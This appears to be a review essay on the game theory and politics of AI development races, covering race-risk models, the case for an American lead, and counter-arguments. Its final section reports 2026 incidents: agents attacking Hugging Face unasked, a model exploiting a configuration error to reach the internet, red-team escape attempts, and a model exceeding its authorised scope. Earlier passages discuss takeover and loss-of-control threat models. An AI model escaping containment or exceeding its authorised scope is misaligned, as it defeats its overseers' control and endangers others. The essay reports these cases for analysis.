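Adding teams usually raises the risk. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% with no information, and from 67% to 83% in the other two cases. More teams can lower the risk when information is private and skill matters a lot, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If those teams knew each other's capabilities, the same change would raise the risk from about 10% to 22%.

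Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help. Splitting them up would help only in rare conditions, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a later paper on market structure by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly shows that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed.

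Armstrong and colleagues also recommended building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries, and steering research towards methods that give little reward for taking risks. Their advice on information was less definite. They favoured sharing more of it when skill and enmity were both low and keeping more of it secret when either was high, but warned that secrecy could damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

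### Testing the assumptions

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. But the model doesn't allow for a developer that can also respond to a rival's restraint, or that may become more careful as its own systems start to look dangerous.

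The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. This leaves out the possibility, which Brundage raised about Bostrom's book, that an AI may have to be safe to be useful. A developer would voluntarily take any precaution that also improved its product. The model applies to the remaining precautions, such as long testing, which take time and mainly protect other people.

When *e* = 1, a disaster is no worse than losing. A team with these preferences would accept almost any risk to avoid defeat, so the figures for *e* = 1 describe an extreme case. Enmity in the model is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. A government that values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and the end of humanity at −19 therefore has an enmity of only 0.05. For two such governments with *µ* = 1, the formulas give a risk of zero with no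 information and about 5% with public information.

With private information, the risk is still about 37%. The governments' scores are so close that each could overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety slightly, and each would rather win with mediocre precautions than lose to a rival whose precautions are no better. This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

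In the model, teams also have no option to stop. Some team always builds the AI, and a team can always choose complete safety if it accepts a lower score. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely at any speed, the only real restraint is not to build it, which is why Roussel and colleagues let states choose to pause.

The last assumption is that only one team builds anything, so the losers' carelessness harms nobody. Later researchers found that changing this assumption and the one about the highest score changed the effect of information.

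### A race with luck in it

Research involves chance, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model. They gave each of two states a probability of winning that depends on the gap between their scores and on a number, *m*, which they called decisiveness:

probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score))

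In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the 2013 version.

More luck generally means less danger, because a state that cuts its precautions may get nothing in return. When *m* is close to zero, neither state takes any risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that risk rises with decisiveness when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own. For public information, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one that depends almost entirely on luck.

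Part of the original result about information still holds. States that know nothing about anyone's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. This has little practical use, since a government can hardly avoid learning something about its own programme. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. But developers now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores.

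Luck can change whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the main worked example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When two states know they are level, luck quickly weakens their incentive to cut safety, because a small cut no longer settles the race. It weakens that incentive less for a state that thinks it is behind and does not know how far.

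No one has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when researchers are searching for an approach that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one and people know what progress requires. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they greatly increased their spending. On this reasoning, a government that expects AI progress to be fast and predictable will act as if *m* is high, whether or not it is. Publishing capabilities is most likely to be harmful then.

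Emery-Xu and colleagues also found historical cases for both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented that build-up. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957. The launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, began to hurry it. The cases show that both effects are plausible, but not how common either is, and they are better evidence about how fast rivals race than about the risk of accidents.

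The researchers then changed the model so that the loser's precautions also affected the risk, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests along the way. This made the race more dangerous whatever the states knew. A state's caution protects it less, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway, and the likely loser is usually the less careful of the two. The 2013 model counts only the winner's risk, so it probably understates the danger of a race in which several developers run powerful systems at once.

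### When safer technology makes the race riskier

In the 2013 model, reducing how much safety slows teams down always lowers the risk. If complete safety slows a team half as much, the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. With two teams and *e* = 1, this would cut the risk from 67% to 33% with private information and to 42% with public information. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states that can wait until they understand a technology better, and found that safety improvements can also increase the risk.

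The model has two states, each with one of three levels of knowledge. Each state can see the other's level and may move up a level in each period. In every period, each state chooses whether to wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without any risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

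In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, the states can settle on a cautious equilibrium. Both wait at first, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Working through the example gives about a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster. If safety research reduces the 21% to 16%, both states use their most powerful version immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements reduce that chance, but only to about 5% at the lowest level the example allows.

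Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each one seems smaller. A safety improvement does harm when it is large enough to persuade a cautious state to use a dangerous system but too small to make that system safe. When enmity is high, however, states may already be using their most dangerous systems, and making those systems safer then lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing small advances until they add up to a large one, or work on a less powerful system that states might use instead.

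The result assumes that governments know the risk accurately and hold back because of it. A government that wrongly believed its AI was safe would use it with or without the improvement, so the improvement would only help. The example also compares the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, and real states might not have reached the cautious one.

The option to wait also changes which races are most dangerous. In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues found that this still holds if enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, because the laggard then waits. But a laggard that hates to lose and has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology may use it immediately, before understanding the dangers. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it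 can then get the same performance more safely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that laggards act recklessly. However, its races were short and simplified, and an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. The finding about race position also came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing.

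Stafford and colleagues advise against treating this result as a general reason for other countries to help a frustrated laggard catch up, because help could also lead a laggard that had given up to gamble. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increased the lowest achievable risk in their model.

### Seeing what a rival does

In all these models, the information a state gets is about its rival's strength. Information could also show whether the rival is holding back, which matters if states can respond to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged that information would play a different role if agreements were possible.

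Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that continually adjust their speed and face a shared risk whenever AI gets ahead of safety. Each can slow down but plan to race if the other does. If companies can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, though, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When the risk is low, the companies race however quickly they could detect cheating. At intermediate levels of risk, they keep holding back only if they would detect cheating soon enough, and when the risk is high enough, restraint is possible however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

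*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a more complicated conclusion about a race in which a company that stops can never start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If detection is slow enough, both may continue until disaster is certain. But when a company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and would ever stop, somewhat faster detection can make things worse. Each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and it loses less by waiting when detection is faster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is very fast.

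Publishing test scores and letting a rival confirm that a project has slowed down are therefore different kinds of transparency. Test scores can lead states to race faster if they discover they are level, while proof of a slowdown gives a rival a reason to slow down too. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who can tell whether a laboratory has paused will probably also learn how advanced its work is.

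## The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to stay ahead rely on an idea also found in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, that a country far ahead of its rival can take precautions it couldn't take if the two were level. They add that the country in front should be a democracy. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the whole argument in 2024. Amodei has since proposed a version in which the democracies slow down but keep their lead.

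### From superintelligence to American leadership

The argument begins with the expectation that superintelligence is close. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

The next step in the argument is that whoever first has superintelligence would gain great power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks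 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is a poor guide to a contest with China. Aschenbrenner's separate argument about nuclear powers is a forecast about weapons that do not exist. He expects that swarms of tiny drones could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

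Aschenbrenner then argues that an authoritarian state would be the worst holder of such power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse to obey. A robotic army would remove that danger, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty, so a dictatorship might become permanent. He says his concern goes beyond American values being better. He does not know which values are right and wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but points to its record, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs. This is an argument from caution, since a wrong guess about the party's intentions might be impossible to undo.

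The fourth step is about safety. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead. In late 2026, analysts estimated the American lead at about half a year, most of which such a delay would use up.

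Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should seek an agreement only once it is clearly winning, because he thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable. The Cold War arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. If both had disarmed almost completely, a small secret programme could have given one of them dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would resemble the second case, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. Once China can see that it will lose, he would have the United States offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

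### Amodei's slower version

American politicians often argue for staying ahead without mentioning using the lead to make AI safer. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI regulation would lose the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes both men, as well as President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

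Amodei has put more weight on safety, but has long argued that democracies should lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI by securing its supply chain, developing the technology quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would then offer the benefits to any country willing to support it, until even its rivals preferred joining to competing.

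Two years later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

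His plan had three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete halt and wanted talks with China to go ahead while the United States kept its export controls.

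Amodei's position differs from racing because he wants the leader to finish later, but he also wants to keep its rivals behind. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims can be compatible if something slows the rivals too.

Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after two years. By then the Americans have done one year's worth of work, so they have gained one extra year for safety, the length of their original lead. But if a shortage of chips holds Chinese companies to three-quarters of full speed, the gap lasts four years and the Americans gain two extra years. On this reasoning, export controls that cause such a shortage let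 American companies slow down for longer before they lose their lead.

Even without controls, Chinese companies might slow down if they depend on copying American models. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might then be enough to slow the whole field and keep their lead. But this is speculation, as the essay acknowledges, because nobody has measured how much foreign models depend on American ones.

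Beijing rejected Amodei's call to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's Foreign Ministry said that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Chinese officials see calls for a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance. These statements suggest that it will be hard to present the same policy as both a shared safety measure and a way to keep China behind, though what China would accept in private may differ.

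### Chips, secrets and state backing

The main way to keep a rival behind is to restrict its access to chips. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters argue that American companies and their allies control most of the supply of chips that leading models need.

*Situational Awareness* supports the controls but gives reasons to think they will not be enough. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. But chips make up only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, and manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5% of Nvidia's price. China could therefore pay much more to make its chips without a proportionate rise in the cost of a data centre. He thought electricity would be a tighter limit on the largest data centres,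 and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total.

Critics say the controls also gave China a reason to make its own chips. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) argues that Beijing responded by investing heavily in domestic alternatives, which weakened American influence. Anthropic instead attributes China's progress to smuggling and other evasion of the controls, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both.

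In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was older than Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The following month, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for such chips case by case; it had previously been expected to refuse them. Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Newsmax replied that chips are not bombs, and that selling them spreads American technology and standards while the government continues to restrict the most advanced hardware.

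The two sides disagree about what winning means. One side wants America to reach superintelligence first, and selling powerful chips to China shortens its lead. The other wants the whole world to use American technology, and would rather China bought American chips than developed competing ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (2025) leaned towards the second view. It said America had to win the race, and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed removing regulations, building data centres and power plants, and exporting American AI to allies, but it also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. The H200 decision moved the policy from denying China powerful chips towards keeping it a generation behind. It also made the controls look negotiable, so a government that planned to slow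 down for several years could not be sure they would protect its lead.

The second instrument is security. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner (2024) complained that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought. He expected American companies to develop methods as useful as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but thought someone could explain the essential ones in an hour-long phone call. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions. The American lead would then disappear before anyone could use it to work on safety.

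The third instrument is state backing. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner expected something similar, though he did not think the government would formally take over the companies. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essays, compares the arrangement he expected to the Pentagon's relationship with arms makers such as Boeing and Lockheed. The companies would join a national effort more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and democratic allies would take part. State backing could pay for security that companies could not afford alone, and a merged project would no longer have to race American competitors. State backing would also give the government much more control over the technology.

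### Would the leader spend its lead?

A lead makes caution possible, but the leader still has to choose to be cautious. In the 2013 model, a leader that knows the size of its lead uses it to improve safety out of self-interest alone.

Real leaders may not know how far ahead they are, and those who do may not want to give up any of their lead. Individual companies also decide whether to use up a country's lead. An American company that is a year ahead of China but a month ahead of its nearest American rival can safely give up only a month. The argument therefore depends heavily on Amodei's second step, which would need government help, including permission for companies to agree on limits that competition law might otherwise forbid.

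Many precautions would reduce the lead only slightly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the premise that America has about ten times as much compute as China, and estimates that the safety rules people were proposing would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1 or 2%. The estimate does not cover a deliberate slowdown of months or years, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner think may be necessary at the most dangerous stage.

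The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, although this is the company's own account. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported his September proposal. But according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump opposed a slowdown because he wanted to preserve the lead over China. A larger lead will not make a government more careful if it treats every month of that lead as too valuable to give up.

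### Power at home

Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators could apply to any government with an obedient robotic army, including the American government. An elected leader who no longer needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate would find it easier to stay in power illegally. Aschenbrenner recognises that the temptation to use superintelligence in this way would be terrible. He hopes the American constitutional tradition of divided power will survive it, but that tradition depends partly on the people AI would replace.

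Amodei has proposed more specific limits. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His concerns include mass surveillance, swarms of fully autonomous weapons and propaganda that AI tailors to each person over many years. Such limits work only if the government accepts them. Newsmax reported that in February 2026 the American defence department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic after months of argument over how the military could use its AI.

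Leaving the technology with companies also has problems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their position as well as the public. Amodei's call for legislation and outside evaluators partly answers this concern, because it would give outsiders the power to check what his company does.

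### Why a rival might refuse

Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept American terms because it would have no better option. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. But that bargain was for countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept its arsenal, and so did China when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The precedent is therefore much better evidence about limiting the spread of a technology among weaker states than about persuading a great power to accept permanent inferiority.

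China would also need to believe the American promise not to interfere. Once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could force it to keep that promise. The offer would be most believable while China could still resist, but on Aschenbrenner's account China would not yet have a reason to accept it. He acknowledges that China might instead try to sabotage the American effort, and hopes that a generous offer would prevent this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks how China would react if its rival were about to gain the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

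The language used to argue for staying ahead may also make agreement harder. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he notes that it did not test political leaders. He accepts that the export controls may be justified, but would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose.

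The New Indian Express reports that Amodei's plan for talks with China has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The United States and China could both accept the ban without conceding the race.

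## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

People who want the United States to stay ahead think that winning would make the country safe. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind this view lead to the opposite conclusion, because if superintelligence would be powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race is likely to bring about the disasters that the racing state hopes to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extended the argument in 2025, and they and Matthew Rendall applied it to international relations in October 2026.

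### The argument in steps

Katzke and Futerman do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival that expected to lose the race would therefore have reason to attack the leading project before it finished.
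4. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would make this more likely.
5. The few people in charge of the system would have the same superiority over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.
6. A state that puts survival first would rather that nobody built superintelligence than face these dangers.
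7. Each state therefore has reason to race only if it expects another to do so, and a way of checking on each other could keep them all from racing.

Anyone who wants to race for national security already accepts premises 1 and 2. A supporter of racing could dismiss the dangers by denying that superintelligence would be decisive, but would then lose the main reason to race. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological advantage, which they thought was still the main American policy in 2024.

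The argument depends most on premise 6, because a state should avoid racing only if the dangers of a race are worse than those that remain under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely the dangers are, and rely instead on the claim that states mainly want security. If a state is already fairly safe under mutual restraint, winning adds little to its security, so even a modest risk of catastrophe outweighs the benefit. The argument is much weaker against racing for gain than against racing out of fear, because a state that wanted to dominate others, or placed a very high value on faster economic growth, might still take the risk.

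### Why a comfortable lead may be dangerous

Katzke and Futerman think that the comfortable lead Aschenbrenner wants could provoke a war. They see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would not need to beat them. Second, the state might keep its progress secret, but others would probably notice the construction, the electricity use, the supply chains and the movements of researchers. Third, its rivals might think they could still win, but this would require a close race, which would leave the leader no time for extra precautions.

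Spying creates a similar problem. Theft would wipe out the American lead, but if the United States makes theft impossible, China has more reason to use force. Strict security might also put off talented researchers and concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles, because it expects the war to stay limited. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The war game is weak evidence because players do not have to live with the consequences of a war.

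Rendall and colleagues are less sure about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

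A race might also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that a nuclear power falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its weapons, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision. A secret cyberattack could also leave a state weaker than it realised, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

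### Losing control, abroad and at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and would do more harm, if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. To be decisive, a system would have to outmatch all existing armies and every other advanced AI at the time. They think this would probably require a very rapid jump in ability, since rivals could see a gradual lead coming and copy it or interfere. Methods of control that work on today's systems might fail on much stronger ones, and a rapid jump would leave little time to develop new methods.

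Supporters of racing can reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, which needs advanced AI both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its abilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can show that the next system would fall outside that range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it also makes the tests less useful.

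Another argument is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers might get six months with each generation of AI, instead of twelve, before a stronger one replaces it. The argument assumes that researchers get no more done per month, which may be wrong if AI does much of the research. But companies in a race would have reason to use most of that AI labour to make their systems more capable.

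The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* remains even if humans keep control of the AI. Aschenbrenner relied on the American constitution, but Katzke and Futerman think the AI itself would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. Deciding on those principles would require public debate, while a race rewards speed and secrecy. This is a serious objection to the claim that racing protects democracy, but it does not show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one, since American institutions might survive in part.

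### What a frightened state would choose

A state that knows the danger may still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It decides to build because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk.

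The example leaves out war and a takeover at home. If these added more than 10 percentage points to the American risk, the United States would be safer holding back. It would also be safer holding back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. In either case, the United States could hold back out of self-interest alone.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers if read in the usual order, but their explanation only makes sense with the numbers as given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

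The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome is worth −40 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 84% confident that its rival will hold back. A government that thinks a dominant rival would end its independence might demand very good verification, even if it would much prefer that nobody raced.

### More dangers and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

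- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A person or group uses AI that obeys them to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they cause a collapse.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems until they can no longer take it back.

Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the first of these five threats, misaligned AI. If, for illustration, each catastrophe had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and removing misaligned AI would lower it only to about 19%. The actual risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that good news about alignment could make misuse more likely.

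Many of the remedies are also political. Laws, treaties and institutional changes take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. A country could therefore win the technical race and still be unprepared for the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider it an open question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could prevent a large one by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. If an intelligence explosion did produce a large lead, it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage.

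They adjust a table of payoffs to show how these points change the race. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes but do not measure how good each one is.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | A state races alone | A state is left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
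| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma after the dangers are added, because it changes only when the value of racing alone falls or the value of mutual restraint rises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have been too cautious in leaving the value of racing alone at 4, since misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war would also threaten a state that raced alone. Lowering that value below 3 at this stage would have produced a trust dilemma without questioning the decisive advantage. The table cannot establish whether the dangers are large enough to justify that change.

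### The least careful developer

Rendall and colleagues add a problem that arises even when every developer means well, which they call the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups separately judge whether it is safe to go ahead, the least cautious group decides for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them will is about 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey shows how widespread the ambition was, but few of those projects could compete for superintelligence.

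Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. The plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then frighten China into accepting American terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, since they think it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

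They admit that AGI's effect on international relations is very hard to predict. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban might not work forever. They argue for avoiding a race even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the possible loss is so large that ignoring the warnings would be foolish.

### What AI companies did in 2026

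All three papers assume that competition makes developers less careful. The clearest support from 2026 is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up.

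Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review.

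*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The episode shows that competition can weaken a company's promises, but not that Anthropic went on to skip a precaution it would otherwise have taken.

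OpenAI's behaviour that summer is evidence to the contrary. The model mainly responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was for internal research, and OpenAI had not planned to release it. In August, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

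Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these measures significantly delayed OpenAI's research, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

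OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it closed, and the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

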